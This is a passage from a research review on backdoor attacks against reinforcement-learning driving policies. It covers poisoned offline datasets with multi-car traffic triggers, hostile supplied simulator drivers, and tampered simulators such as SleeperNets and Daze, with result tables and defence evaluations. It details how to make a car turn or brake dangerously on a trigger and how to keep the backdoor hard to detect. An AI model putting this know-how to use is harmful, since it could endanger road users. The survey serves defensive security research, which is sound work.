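There were three triggers, each involving two cars:

- Synchronised pass: both cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side.
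- Pass and overtake: one car passes on one side while the other overtakes.
- Brake and overtake: one car brakes suddenly ahead and to the left while the other overtakes.

The planted response was a sudden left turn or sudden braking. It began only when the victim was more than 10 metres from another vehicle, which would help the attackers avoid being caught in the crash. The poisoning rate was 10%.

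The main measure is the mission violation rate, the share of drives in which the car fails to reach its destination safely. The table shows the average reward followed by this rate, each calculated over 100 drives, for the left-turn attack on a policy trained with the CoptiDICE algorithm.

| Map | Trigger | Clean policy | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Synchronised pass | 388 / 0.00 | 368 / 0.00 | 8 / 1.00 |
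| Easy | Pass and overtake | 388 / 0.00 | 360 / 0.00 | 15 / 1.00 |
| Easy | Brake and overtake | 388 / 0.00 | 385 / 0.00 | 131 / 0.90 |
| Medium | Synchronised pass | 319 / 0.23 | 310 / 0.15 | 43 / 1.00 |
| Medium | Pass and overtake | 319 / 0.23 | 300 / 0.21 | 38 / 0.89 |
| Medium | Brake and overtake | 319 / 0.23 | 303 / 0.34 | 69 / 0.73 |
| Hard | Synchronised pass | 267 / 0.18 | 268 / 0.33 | 82 / 1.00 |
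| Hard | Pass and overtake | 267 / 0.18 | 255 / 0.29 | 46 / 1.00 |
| Hard | Brake and overtake | 267 / 0.18 | 246 / 0.21 | 76 / 0.56 |

The synchronised pass made the policy fail every time on all three maps. The brake-and-overtake trigger was less reliable, probably because its timing is the most complicated. Without a trigger, the poisoned policy received nearly as much reward as the clean one, although its higher failure rate on the hard map might reveal the poisoning.

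The mission violation rate counts every failed drive, whether or not the policy made the planted left turn, so it is not an attack success rate. Like Yu and Liu in their roundabout test, Chen and colleagues give no figure for the clean policy in the same trigger traffic. This gap matters most for the brake-and-overtake trigger, since a car braking suddenly nearby is a hazard for any driver. They do report the victim's average distance from the clean policy's path. For the synchronised pass on the easy map, this rose from 1.47 without the trigger to 107 with it, so the trigger clearly changed the car's behaviour.

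With the synchronised pass as the trigger, sudden braking worked about as well as the left turn, and every drive again failed. With the other two triggers, between 53% and 85% of drives failed.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The main results give the clean policy a reward of 319 on the medium map and 267 on the hard one, but the comparison of the two planted responses reverses them, so the medium and hard rows appear to be swapped in one of the two places. The table above follows the main results. The paper also tests triggers that use only one car. On the medium and hard maps, every figure for a single car passing is identical to the figure for two cars, which looks like a copying error because the planted response was supposed to be different. A test of different vehicle sizes, supposedly all on the easy map, lists the clean rewards of all three maps. The main finding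 doesn't depend on these details, but the smaller comparisons are hard to trust.

### Cloning, BCQ and CoptiDICE

Since the attacker doesn't know how the developer will train the policy, the attack has to work on different algorithms. Chen and colleagues first compared three algorithms, using the synchronised pass and the left turn.

Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards. BCQ, or batch-constrained Q-learning, estimates the value of each action but considers only actions similar to those in the data. CoptiDICE estimates how often a good policy would reach each recorded situation and gives more weight to records of the situations it would reach often.

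| Map | Algorithm | Clean policy fails | Poisoned policy fails, no trigger | Poisoned policy fails, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Cloning | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Easy | BCQ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Easy | CoptiDICE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Medium | Cloning | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Medium | BCQ | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Medium | CoptiDICE | 0.23 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Hard | Cloning | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
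| Hard | BCQ | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Hard | CoptiDICE | 0.18 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The attack on cloning did not work on the hard map. The poisoned policy failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it, and its reward fell only from 219 to 193. Cloning ignores rewards, so the attacker's false rewards have no effect on it, but this can't fully explain the result because the attack worked well on cloning on the easy map. On that map, though, poisoning also cut the policy's reward in ordinary traffic from 211 to 95, which a developer would probably notice.

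Cloned policies can be backdoored. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) attacked policies in a car-racing game by adding a small red square to some images in which the recorded driver was accelerating. They altered about 2.3% of the data without changing the recorded actions. When the square appeared, the poisoned policy accelerated 96% of the time, compared with 31% for an unpoisoned policy, and its normal score hardly changed. A policy has to learn a much finer distinction to recognise a traffic trigger, because cars overtake all the time in clean data, whereas the red square never appears there.

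Kalra and colleagues also found that the trigger's timing matters. Showing the square at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, but showing it at moments when the policy was very sure of a different action lowered the score to −4,732. Accelerating is dangerous in a sharp bend but harmless on a straight road, for example. A failure rate therefore depends on where the trigger appears as well as on how reliably the policy responds to it.

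Chen and colleagues used CoptiDICE, the most vulnerable of the three algorithms, for most of their experiments. They chose it because it performed best on MetaDrive in Liu, Guo and colleagues' *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). It earned the highest average reward, 0.55 on the benchmark's scale, but its safety cost was 2.22, against a limit of 1. A developer who enforced the limit would have rejected it. The best algorithm within the limit was the constrained decision transformer (CDT), with a reward of 0.34 and a cost of 0.59.

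In a separate test by Chen and colleagues, CDT failed in 65% to 73% of drives with the trigger and 15% to 34% without it. The backdoor was still serious, but weaker than in CoptiDICE. The team suspects that CDT sometimes avoids the planted action because it chooses actions partly at random.

They also tried cloning only the safe drives, those with a safety cost below 10. This didn't remove the poisoned drives, because their costs were low too. With the trigger, the policy failed in 71% to 92% of drives. Even on the hard map, where ordinary cloning had resisted the attack, the failure rate rose from 36% to 71%. Discarding risky drives may have left the poisoned ones as a larger share of the data.

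The poisoned drives were much shorter than normal ones, so they formed a slight cluster of low-cost, low-reward drives in the dataset, which an auditor could check first.

### Smoothing and noisy gradients

Chen and colleagues tried two defences during training. They excluded most existing backdoor defences because these are designed to detect fixed triggers, though that reason does not apply to more general detectors.

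The first defence smooths the recorded actions by averaging each one with its neighbours. Against the braking attack, this reduced the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31%, and the reward on the easy map recovered from 35 to 319. The failure rate under the left-turn attack stayed at 100% on every map.

Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing struggles with turns because turns combine steering and speed. The length of the planted action may also matter. Averaging full throttle (+1), one step of full braking (−1) and full throttle again gives +0.33, so the braking disappears. If the planted action lasts ten steps, the same averaging leaves the middle eight unchanged. Also, even a weakened left turn can take a car off the road, whereas weak braking only slows it down. The paper doesn't give the lengths of the planted actions, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

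Smoothing might also remove genuine emergency braking from the data. Chen and colleagues report how the smoothed policies drove when the trigger was present, but not when it was absent, so it isn't clear how the defence affects driving in ordinary traffic.

The second defence was DP-SGD, a training method originally designed for privacy. Each batch of training data produces a gradient, which is the change to the network's weights that would improve its performance on that batch. DP-SGD limits the size of unusually large gradients and adds random noise, so that a few strange records can't have too much influence. With DP-SGD, the failure rate stayed at 100% for both planted actions on all three maps, although the cars got slightly further before failing. The likely reason is that one record in ten was poisoned, which is enough to influence training without producing unusually large gradients.

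### How often real traffic would set it off

A backdoor is hard to hide if normal traffic keeps triggering it. To estimate how often this would happen, Chen and colleagues searched NGSIM, a set of vehicle trajectories that the US Department of Transportation collected on two motorways and two city streets in 2005 and 2006. For the synchronised pass, they looked for two cars that passed a third within ten seconds, one on each side, and ended up level with each other about 50 feet ahead of it.

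From a sample of 50,000 records, they estimated frequencies of 0.130% for the synchronised pass, 0.100% for pass and overtake, and 0.065% for brake and overtake. The first figure is a share of all passing events, not of driving time. The other two use the same total because there was no better one, and they come from cruder searches. For brake and overtake, the program only checked whether a car stayed about 50 feet ahead for three seconds, which doesn't really match the trigger.

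Even a rate of 0.13% may be too high for an attacker. If other vehicles pass a car 20 times an hour, it would encounter a synchronised pass about once every 38 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would encounter about 26 an hour. Accidental activation could be more frequent than this, since the backdoor responds to a wide range of speeds and perhaps to looser formations. Operators of a large fleet would probably discover the backdoor within the first day, though possibly through crashes.

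A developer could find the backdoor earlier in simulation if the simulated traffic sometimes produces the trigger formation. Rule-driven cars that rarely overtake might never form it.

### How far the result carries over

Chen and colleagues describe their target as end-to-end driving, in which a policy turns raw sensor data directly into steering and throttle. But in MetaDrive, their policy received 259 numbers describing the car's own motion, the route ahead and the distances to nearby objects. A real car has to detect the other vehicles first, and one of them may be hidden or badly tracked. When the team simulated fog by deleting 5% of the distance readings, the CoptiDICE policy still failed in 89% of drives with the trigger. This is some evidence that the attack tolerates noise, but real sensors make worse errors than missing readings. Nobody has tested the attack on a physical car.

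The attacker also needs a lot of poisoned data. Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 9,000 MetaDrive drives across nine tasks, or about 1,000 per task. Poisoning 10% of one task would take about 100 staged drives and 100 near misses, which is easy in a simulator. For a dataset of 100,000 real traffic scenes, the attacker would need 10,000 staged drives and 10,000 near misses, all with convincing sensor data. The team tested poisoning rates from 10% to 40% but none lower. Higher rates made the trigger more reliable but made ordinary driving worse. Adding more attacking cars at the same rate made the trigger less reliable.

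Later attacks outside traffic suggest that poisoning rates below 10% can work. *TrojanTO* (2025) reports an attack success rate of 72% at an average poisoning rate of 0.3% on a set of standard offline RL tasks, compared with 37% for BAFFLE's method at 10%. Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *CS-GBA* that poisoning records at random is wasteful, and they concentrate on those where the learner's value estimates are furthest off. Neither paper shows that a multi-car trigger would work at such low rates, since a policy also has to learn to distinguish the trigger from ordinary traffic.

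The experiments used only offline RL with one learning car. Chen and colleagues say that poisoning has equivalent effects in online RL, where the policy keeps driving in a simulator as it learns, because both kinds of learner train on poisoned data. They give no experiment to support this, and it is doubtful because an online learner that tries the planted left turn will leave the road and receive the real penalty of −10, which counts against the false reward in the log.

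This correction works only if the trigger appears while the policy is training in the simulator. If the simulated traffic never forms the trigger pattern, this training can't correct the false recorded reward, and the backdoor might survive. The result would then depend on how the other simulated cars drive.

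## When other drivers in the simulation come from an untrusted source

Developers often get the other drivers from outside sources. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2020) describe SMARTS, a driving simulator from Huawei with a "Social Agent Zoo", a shared library of drivers that they expected other researchers to expand. A developer can mark out a difficult piece of road, such as an unprotected left turn, where drivers from the library take over the surrounding cars. The developer can then collect training experience only there. SMARTS's *Agent Zoo* page lists drivers from a 2022 competition. Each contribution is a software package containing a trained model and the code that runs it.

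Some suppliers release only a network. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, released drivers with about 50,000 parameters that reached their goals 99.8% of the time in unseen Waymo scenes. Other suppliers keep the model private. *TorchDriveEnv* (Lavington, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) connects to a commercial online service that places the other cars and chooses their movements at every step. In the paper's tests, policies trained on empty roads did not cope with other cars, while policies trained among the service's cars did reasonably well with or without them, which helps explain why developers want such traffic.

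### Steering a learner through its neighbour

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an attacker can achieve by changing only another agent's policy. Their setting has a learner and one peer. The peer has a normal policy π₁⁰, which the attacker replaces with π₁. The learner then trains honestly on its real reward, and the attacker wants it to end up with a target policy π₂†. Because a strangely behaved peer might attract attention, the attacker also wants π₁ to stay close to π₁⁰:

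minimise Cost(π₁, π₁⁰), such that every near-best response to π₁ matches π₂†

This is one optimisation inside another. The learner searches for the policy with the highest return against π₁, and the attacker searches for a π₁ that makes the target policy the result of that search. "Near-best" means within ε of the best return, which allows for imperfect training. The learned policy has to match the target only in states the learner reaches. In its simplest form, the penalty for altering the peer's policy is the change in the peer's action probabilities, summed over states.

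For neural networks, the team turned the strict requirement into a penalty:

minimise L(π₁, π₁⁰) + λ·[ρ(π₁, π₂*) − ρ(π₁, π₂†)]

Here L measures how far the peer departs from its normal policy, ρ is the learner's return, and π₂* is the learner's best response to π₁. The bracketed term is the return the learner would lose by following the target, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to closing that gap. To solve this, the attacker trains a stand-in for the learner, alternating between updates to the peer and updates to the stand-in.

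A small game shows the limits of the method. The peer picks a or b. The learner earns 1 for making the same choice, r for doing nothing, and 0 otherwise. The peer normally picks a, so the learner does too. If the attacker wants the learner to do nothing, its best plan is to make the peer choose at random, which reduces the expected reward for guessing to 0.5. When r is below 0.5, the attack fails however the peer behaves. An attacker who could edit the reward would raise r above 1.

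The slip road has similar limits. The follower can set the value of merging anywhere from −10, by never yielding, to +1, by always yielding, but it can't make the collision itself rewarding.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable π₁ exists is NP-hard, even with a finite number of states and actions. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can answer the question in every case. The problem is hard because the peer affects both the learner's reward in a state and how often the learner reaches that state. Checking one proposed π₁ is much easier. If the learner keeps returning to every state, the attacker only has to compare the target with policies that differ from it in a single state. The theorem gives a developer little protection, because it concerns the hardest cases and an attacker needs only one harmful target that works.

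They also prove a minimum cost for any attack that succeeds:

Cost ≥ ½(1 − γ) · χ / (R + γV)

χ is the most that the learner could gain, with the normal peer, by departing from the target in one state. R and V are the largest sizes of the reward and of the learner's value function. The more the target would cost the learner in normal traffic, the further the peer has to depart from normal driving. With γ = 0.99, however, the first factor is only 0.005, so the guaranteed minimum can be tiny.

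The maximum cost is known only for a special case, in which the peer affects the learner's rewards but never the next state, and the learner visits every state whatever the peer does. In that case, the attack is possible if the most favourable peer can make the target best by at least ε, and an attacker can compute the attack efficiently. Traffic falls outside this case because a follower that brakes changes the gap, and therefore the next state.

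The experiments used a nine-state navigation task, a warehouse, and two games in which agents push each other away from a goal. The attack became harder when the peer sometimes returned to its normal policy and when the learner was further from optimal. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open what happens with more than two agents. One supplied car might have little influence on a busy simulated road, but a developer who uses SMARTS as intended may fill the whole training area with supplied cars.

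### Paying the learner for a mistake

Liu and colleagues used a supplied opponent to plant a backdoor. In their Supply-Chain Backdoor attack, the opponent has the same access as an honest one. It receives its own observations and makes legal moves, but it can't read or change the learner's observations, rewards or parameters. The attacker also doesn't know which algorithm the developer uses.

The attack works because, in a competitive game, an opponent can reward the learner by playing badly. Suppose the learner stands still after a trigger and the opponent then gives away several points. Those points raise the learner's Q-value for standing still after the trigger. If standing still costs c and a gift worth B arrives k steps later, the learner does better by standing still whenever

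γᵏ·B > c

Any algorithm that learns to maximise return can pick this up, so the attacker doesn't have to know the details.

The supplied agent switches between four modes. Most of the time it plays to win. At each step of this normal play, it has a small chance of starting the trigger, which in the main tests means making no move for four steps. It then returns to normal play and checks whether the learner makes the planted moves. If the learner does, the agent plays to lose until it has given away a set amount, then plays to win again. Otherwise, it keeps playing to win.

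The agent uses a small separate network to infer the learner's moves from changes on the screen, with an accuracy above 99.5%. It also has a policy trained to lose quickly, even to an opponent that isn't trying to score. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the other player's fist, and in Surround, where players steer around an enclosed area, it drives into the nearest wall.

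Liu and colleagues describe their main setting as 3% data corruption, where 3% is the chance of starting a trigger at each step of normal play. A trigger starts after about 33 such steps and lasts for four, so trigger moves take up roughly a tenth of the time when the agent isn't deliberately losing. This makes the 3% figure hard to compare with the poisoning rates in the offline experiments.

### Results in Atari games

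Self-driving cars are one motivation for the paper, but its main tests use three two-player Atari games. The team trained learners with PPO and with DQN, an older algorithm that learns Q-values directly. Each learner used either a convolutional network, which took the last ten frames as input, or an LSTM, which could also retain information from earlier frames.

The table gives the PPO learner's average return at 3% injection, first against an opponent that never uses the trigger, then against one that makes trigger moves in 30% of its steps.

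| Game | Network | Attack success, PPO | Attack success, DQN | Score, no triggers | Score, with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Convolutional | 34.4% | 31.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |
| Pong | LSTM | 48.0% | 39.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | Convolutional | 35.0% | 33.8% | 87.6 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | LSTM | 91.3% | 86.5% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Surround | Convolutional | 67.3% | 53.4% | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Surround | LSTM | 83.2% | 84.4% | 9.0 | 0.7 |

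The headline success rate of over 90% comes from a single test, Boxing with an LSTM and PPO. BackdooRL, whose attacker controls the whole training job, reached 93.6% in the same test, so supplying an opponent was nearly as effective despite giving the attacker less access. In Pong with a convolutional network, about two-thirds of triggers failed.

Memory made the learner more vulnerable in every game. The gift arrives after the planted moves, and by then the trigger may have left the ten frames that a convolutional network takes as input. A network with memory can still connect the gift to the trigger. Yu and Liu's motorway triggers relied on the same ability.

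Liu and colleagues also argue that close interaction raises vulnerability. A Pong player can do well by following the ball and ignoring the other paddle, whereas a boxer has to watch the opponent and can score many points if the opponent stops defending. The LSTM results fit this explanation, but the convolutional results fit it less well because Boxing was no more vulnerable than Pong.

The fall of more than 80% in the learner's score depended on how often the opponent used triggers. In Boxing with an LSTM and PPO, the score fell by 84% when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on triggers, but by only 18% when it spent 10%. A game player has to be tricked repeatedly to lose this badly, whereas a car might crash after being tricked once.

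The backdoor wasn't always well hidden. An unpoisoned convolutional Pong player scored 18.9. At 1% injection, the player scored 18.8 and the attack succeeded 33.4% of the time. Raising the injection rate to 3% increased the success rate by only one percentage point and lowered the score to 15.3, and at 5% the score was 12.2. In Surround, 1% injection left the reward during training unchanged but increased the average length of a game from 1,241 steps to 1,837. The paper reports no noticeable difference in such measures, but a developer with a clean run for comparison would almost certainly notice the longer games.

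Simple planted behaviour was easier to teach. In Pong with an LSTM, the attack succeeded 62% to 67% of the time when the planted response repeated one move three times, but 22% to 24% of the time when it mixed moves. This suggests that steady braking would be easier to plant in a car than a precise series of manoeuvres.

The team also let the attacker learn when to use the trigger during training. The attack's success rate rose above 80% in training but fell to between 12% and 26% in later Pong tests, well below the rates with random timing. The attacker had learned to pick moments when the planted moves did not hurt the learner. A driving experiment could mislead in the same way if the trigger mostly appeared on an empty road, where sudden braking does no harm.

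Liu and colleagues tried to remove the backdoor from their Surround player, an LSTM policy trained with PPO, by training it further against normal opponents. The attack's success rate fell from 83.2% to 78.5% after 64,000 extra steps and to 69.5% after 128,000, barely changing over the last 25,000. As with BackdooRL, the trigger probably appears too rarely in normal play for retraining to remove the response. Training against opponents that perform the trigger and then keep playing to win might work better, but the developer would first have to guess the trigger.

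The paper's additional experiments are no closer to driving on roads. In a four-player volleyball version of Pong, the attack succeeded 42.1% of the time against a single victim. In Simple Push, where two agents move freely on a plane and choose continuous actions, it succeeded 78% of the time at 3% injection. But the learner's average return in Simple Push fell from −24.4 to −42.7 even without triggers, so a developer would have had good reason to reject the trained policy.

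### What would carry over to a road

A supplied driver has fewer ways to reward a learner than a game opponent does, because drivers don't gain points when other drivers lose them. Another car can hit the learner, block it or let it through, but most of a driving reward has nothing to do with other cars. Of the eight terms in Sisask and colleagues' reward function, only the penalty for hitting another vehicle refers to other cars directly. At the penalty's highest setting, a crash at 10 m/s (36 km/h) takes away 2 points, more than another driver could make up for by helping the learner. A car gains the same 2 points by reaching eight waypoints, the maximum in an episode.

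Some reward functions give less protection. Cornelisse and colleagues give 1 point for reaching the goal and deduct 0.75 for a collision, after which the car can keep driving. If another car blocked the only way through and moved aside only after being hit, the learner could earn more reward overall by hitting it once. Lavington and colleagues use no collision penalty. A crash ends the drive, so the car loses only the reward it would have earned afterwards, which is very little if it is stuck.

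Blocking rewards is probably a more realistic method than giving them. Liu and colleagues tested something like it in a cooperative version of volleyball Pong, where the attacker is the victim's teammate. The attacker played normally when the victim made the planted moves and badly otherwise. The attack succeeded 41.7% of the time at 3% injection, but the victim's score without triggers dropped from 12.1 to 10.0. On a road, a supplied car could hold up the learner until the learner did what the attacker wanted, but a developer might notice the many slow drives.

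Mohammadi and colleagues' analysis suggests a method that needs no gift or punishment. In the slip-road example, merging now is better than waiting only if the follower yields more than about 96% of the time. Suppose followers in the simulation normally yield 90% of the time, so the learner waits. The supplied follower also normally yields 90% of the time, but it always yields after briefly slowing twice. Merging after that signal is worth +1, compared with 0.61 for waiting, so the learner is right to merge immediately. On a real road, an attacker could give the same signal and then not yield.

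The planted action in this example isn't a mistake during training, so the attacker doesn't have to make up for any lost reward. The crash penalty doesn't prevent the action either, because the supplied follower always avoids the crash. Neither Mohammadi and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested such an attack, but it follows from how expected return is calculated.

The signal would have to be uncommon in the rest of the traffic. If other followers sometimes dip their speed twice by chance, and then yield 90% of the time, the learner does better by waiting unless the supplied follower produces nearly two-thirds of the double dips the learner encounters. The trigger in the Atari tests, four steps without a move, would be a poor choice on a motorway because cars there hold their speed most of the time.

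A developer might also find it hard to say that the resulting policy is faulty, because human drivers do slow down to offer a gap and a good policy should respond. An attacker would exploit the car's ability to judge whether others will yield based on how they have driven over the past few seconds, which Zhou and colleagues give as an example of what multi-agent learning is for.

How much a policy can learn from those few seconds depends on its design. Gigaflow's network had no memory, and the drivers that Cornelisse and colleagues released take only the current moment as input. Lavington and colleagues give their learner three frames. PufferDrive's default model includes an LSTM, which Sisask and colleagues kept in one of their two policies. If the Atari results carry over, a model with an LSTM would be the most vulnerable to triggers that unfold over time. A policy without memory could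 still learn to rely on a following vehicle at a particular speed and distance.

The attack also depends on the form in which a driver is supplied. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker needs slightly more than a plain neural network, because it has to track its own reward and switch between modes. In a competitive game, the attacker can also use that reward to work out how much it has given the learner. In traffic, it could infer much less from its own reward, so it would have to estimate what the learner gained. The need for extra code is a smaller obstacle in traffic simulation, because SMARTS already accepts code along with the model, and the owner of an online service can run any program on it.

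Anyone who can get a developer to install hostile code may have easier ways to interfere with training, such as changing the reward directly. Liu and colleagues made much the same objection to earlier attacks. The objection is weaker if the supplied drivers run outside the developer's computer, either in separate processes on other machines, which SMARTS supports, or as an online service. This can protect the reward code, but the learner still trains among the cars those drivers control.

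### What self-play leaves open

A developer can avoid outside drivers altogether by training in self-play, but other training inputs can still come from outside. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes training in which each road user's starting point and goal come from Waymo's recordings. Someone who altered those recordings couldn't dictate how the cars drive, but could influence which conflicts they practise and how often.

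An outside model can also be part of the reward. *SPACeR* rewards the learner at every step for acting as a reference model of human driving would. If a developer downloaded a reference model with a backdoor, it could directly raise the reward for the planted action whenever the trigger appeared. This would give an attacker much more influence than supplying a driver, which can affect the learner's reward only through gaps, delays and collisions.

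Self-play still depends on the simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a backdoor attack by a tampered simulator that neither reads nor changes the learner's reward.

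## When the simulator itself has been tampered with

A supplied driver can influence a learner only through how it drives, but the simulator determines the result of every car's commands. Whoever alters the simulator can therefore make an action fail, succeed or do nothing, even if none of the drivers in the traffic are malicious. Programmers write the rules of movement by hand in simulators such as SUMO or MetaDrive, whereas a world model learns them from recordings, so an attacker can corrupt it without changing any code.

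### Rewriting rewards after the drive

Earlier backdoor attacks on learners in a simulator relied on changing the reward. The simplest version shows the learner a trigger in a few training steps, then replaces the reward with +c if the learner takes the attacker's target action and −c if it doesn't. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) showed that this fixed reward can fail in two ways. Later rewards may outweigh it, so the learner does better by ignoring the trigger. For the merging car, a bonus of 1 for pulling across won't make up for a collision penalty of 10. The fixed reward can also distort ordinary behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, the learner takes a slow route to the finish because the trigger states along it give a bonus.

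Their own attack waits until a drive is over. By then the attacker knows which rewards followed each step and can cancel them. In a poisoned step, the new reward is

r = 1[a = a⁺] − γ·V(s′)

where a⁺ is the target action, 1[a = a⁺] equals 1 if the learner took it and 0 otherwise, and V(s′) is the value of the state that came next. When the learner works out its return, it adds γ·V(s′) back. The future drops out, leaving 1 for obeying and 0 for anything else, even if obeying led to a crash. The attacker also corrects the reward of the step before, so the learner has no reason to seek or avoid the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy under these rewards always obeys the trigger and otherwise performs as well as an honestly trained one.

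The SleeperNets paper tests its attack in six environments, including a self-driving task, and reports higher attack success than earlier methods at poisoning rates below 0.05%. That figure summarizes all the experiments and is not specific to the driving task.

The attacker needs to write to the victim's training memory, which in practice means breaking into the training server. The team cites 5,175 breaches from a Verizon report, but that count doesn't measure how often an intruder could reach an RL training run. A developer could detect the false rewards by recalculating them, as with a poisoned log.

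### Making disobedience costly

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the same three researchers and Wo Wei Lin describe Daze, an attack that does not tamper with the reward. The attacker publishes a working simulator that contains a small hidden routine. The simulator receives actions and returns states, and the developer's code calculates the reward, as is common with the robotics simulators MuJoCo and PyBullet. The attacker knows neither the reward nor the task, so the attack needs a punishment that works in almost any task.

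Random actions provide one. In any state s, there is some action a for which

Q(s, a) ≥ the average of Q(s, a′) over all actions a′

because the largest number in a list can't be smaller than the list's average. The two sides are equal for the best action only if all actions are worth the same. Suppose the merging car can choose between four actions worth 0.6, 0.5, −0.2 and −4. A good policy gets 0.6, while a car that picks at random gets about −0.78 on average. Taking away the learner's control therefore costs it reward, whatever the developer has chosen to reward.

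The tampered simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the learner's observation. If the learner responds with the target action, the simulator discards the action, removes the trigger, leaves the scene unchanged and lets the learner choose again. If the learner chooses any other action, the simulator "dazes" it by replacing its commands with random ones for several steps. For the merging car, choosing the target action causes a delay of one step, which reduces its return from 0.6 to about 0.59. Choosing any other action gives an expected return of about −0.78, or less if the random driving continues. The car therefore learns to choose the target action when the trigger appears, even though the developer's reward is unaltered.

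The training data never shows the learner the target action's real effect. If the action is full throttle, the simulated car does not move, so the data leaves out the crash that full throttle would cause on a road. A supplied follower that always yields after a secret signal would exploit the same weakness, because it also makes a dangerous action safe during training.

Observations in the dazed steps have their own mark, such as added noise, so the learner can tell these steps from normal driving. The random commands then do less damage to what it learns about driving without the trigger.

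The team proves that the best possible policy in the tampered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears, and that in every state without the trigger it is also the best policy for the untampered simulator. A learner that finds this policy therefore has a backdoor that works every time and does not worsen its ordinary driving.

Both proofs assume that if a policy does no better than random in some state, there is another policy that beats it in every state and is better than random everywhere. Traffic sometimes violates this assumption. For example, once a collision has become unavoidable, every action may be worth the same. The team argues that the results should usually hold despite such exceptions, as long as the learner can still reach states where its choices matter. But the strength of the punishment will vary, because a few random commands do little harm on an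 empty motorway and a lot in a busy merge.

Training rarely produces a perfect policy, so the proofs can't show how often the backdoor will work in practice. The implemented version of Daze also differs slightly from the one in the proofs. In the proofs, the simulation continues after the learner obeys the trigger as if the trigger had never appeared. In the implementation, the simulation pauses for one step, which the developer's code still scores. Obeying would therefore slightly raise the learner's total reward if the code rewards every step without a crash, and slightly lower it if the code gives a penalty for every step.

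### Results in games and robot tasks

The team attacked PPO learners in four Atari games, three MuJoCo control tasks and two robot tasks of its own. The table shows averages over five training runs. "Trigger steps" is the poisoning rate the team reports, and "random steps" is the additional share of training in which the simulator overrode the learner.

| Task | Trigger steps | Random steps | Attack success | Return, unpoisoned | Return, poisoned |
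|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (MuJoCo) | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,736 | 1,628 |
| Hopper (MuJoCo) | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,085 | 2,322 |
| Reacher (MuJoCo) | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.4 | −5.1 |
| Intersection (robot) | 1% | 2.3% | 92.3% | 238 | 227 |
| Waiter (robot) | 1% | 1.7% | 93.2% | 441 | 393 |
| Q*bert (Atari) | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 17,322 | 18,052 |
| Frogger (Atari) | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 380 | 480 |
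| Pacman (Atari) | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 629 | 592 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 477 | 466 |

In the intersection task, the simulator interfered with 3.3% of all steps, more than three times the quoted rate. Clean performance held up well in most tasks. The largest loss was 11%, in the waiter task, where results also varied a lot between runs.

SleeperNets reached 100% in all four Atari games, so Daze's advantage there is that it needs less access. In the MuJoCo tasks, where actions are continuous, SleeperNets reached only 0% to 7.5%. But SleeperNets was designed for discrete actions and the team had to adapt it, so a better adaptation might score higher.

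The triggers were much easier to recognise than a manoeuvre in traffic. In MuJoCo, the simulator attached an extra number to the observation as a flag, and in Atari it drew a small chequered pattern in the corner of the screen.

Daze also worked on other learning algorithms. With TD3, an algorithm for continuous control, it succeeded at least 99.5% of the time in the three MuJoCo tasks. It was less reliable with DQN, succeeding in Breakout 74.1% of the time with triggers in 0.3% of steps and 90.1% of the time with triggers in 1%.

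The length of the punishment mattered more than the number of triggers. In Hopper, with triggers in 1% of steps, the success rate rose from 40% to 96% when the team made the dazed periods 16 times as long. With those longer periods, triggers in only 0.25% of steps were enough for a 95% success rate. Raising the share to 2% lowered the rate to 86%. An attacker therefore has little reason to show the trigger often, and a rare trigger is harder for a developer to notice by watching a few drives.

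### Two robots at a crossroads

Of these experiments, the intersection task is the most like driving. The team built a small crossroads surrounded by flat walls, and a nearly identical simulated copy in PyBullet. The learner, a small wheeled research robot called a TurtleBot2, had to cross from the south side to the north. A second TurtleBot approached from the east under a fixed program. It stopped just before the crossroads for a random time, then either drove straight across or turned right to the north, with equal probability. The learner had to wait until the other robot was out of the way.

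The learner observed the last eight 84 × 84 pixel images from a depth camera, which records distances instead of colours. The learner's action set the target speeds of its left and right wheels, each between −1 and 1. It earned reward for getting closer to the goal and 200 points for reaching it. It lost 5 points for each step it spent in the crossroads before the other robot had crossed, another 5 for each step within 0.6 metres of that robot, and 100 for a collision.

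The trigger was a small plus-shaped object in front of the camera, and the target action was full speed on both wheels. During training, the simulator varied the object's size, position and depth values so that the policy would also recognise a real object.

In simulation, Daze succeeded 92.3% of the time and lowered the average return without the trigger only from 238.4 to 226.7. SleeperNets succeeded more often, at 99.8%, but its average return was 158.6, with a standard deviation of 137.7 across runs. Some of those policies had probably failed to learn the task, which a developer would notice.

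Part of the 92.3% may be ordinary driving, because driving at full speed is sensible once the other robot has gone, whether or not a plus sign is in view. The team does not report how often an unpoisoned policy does the same when the trigger is present.

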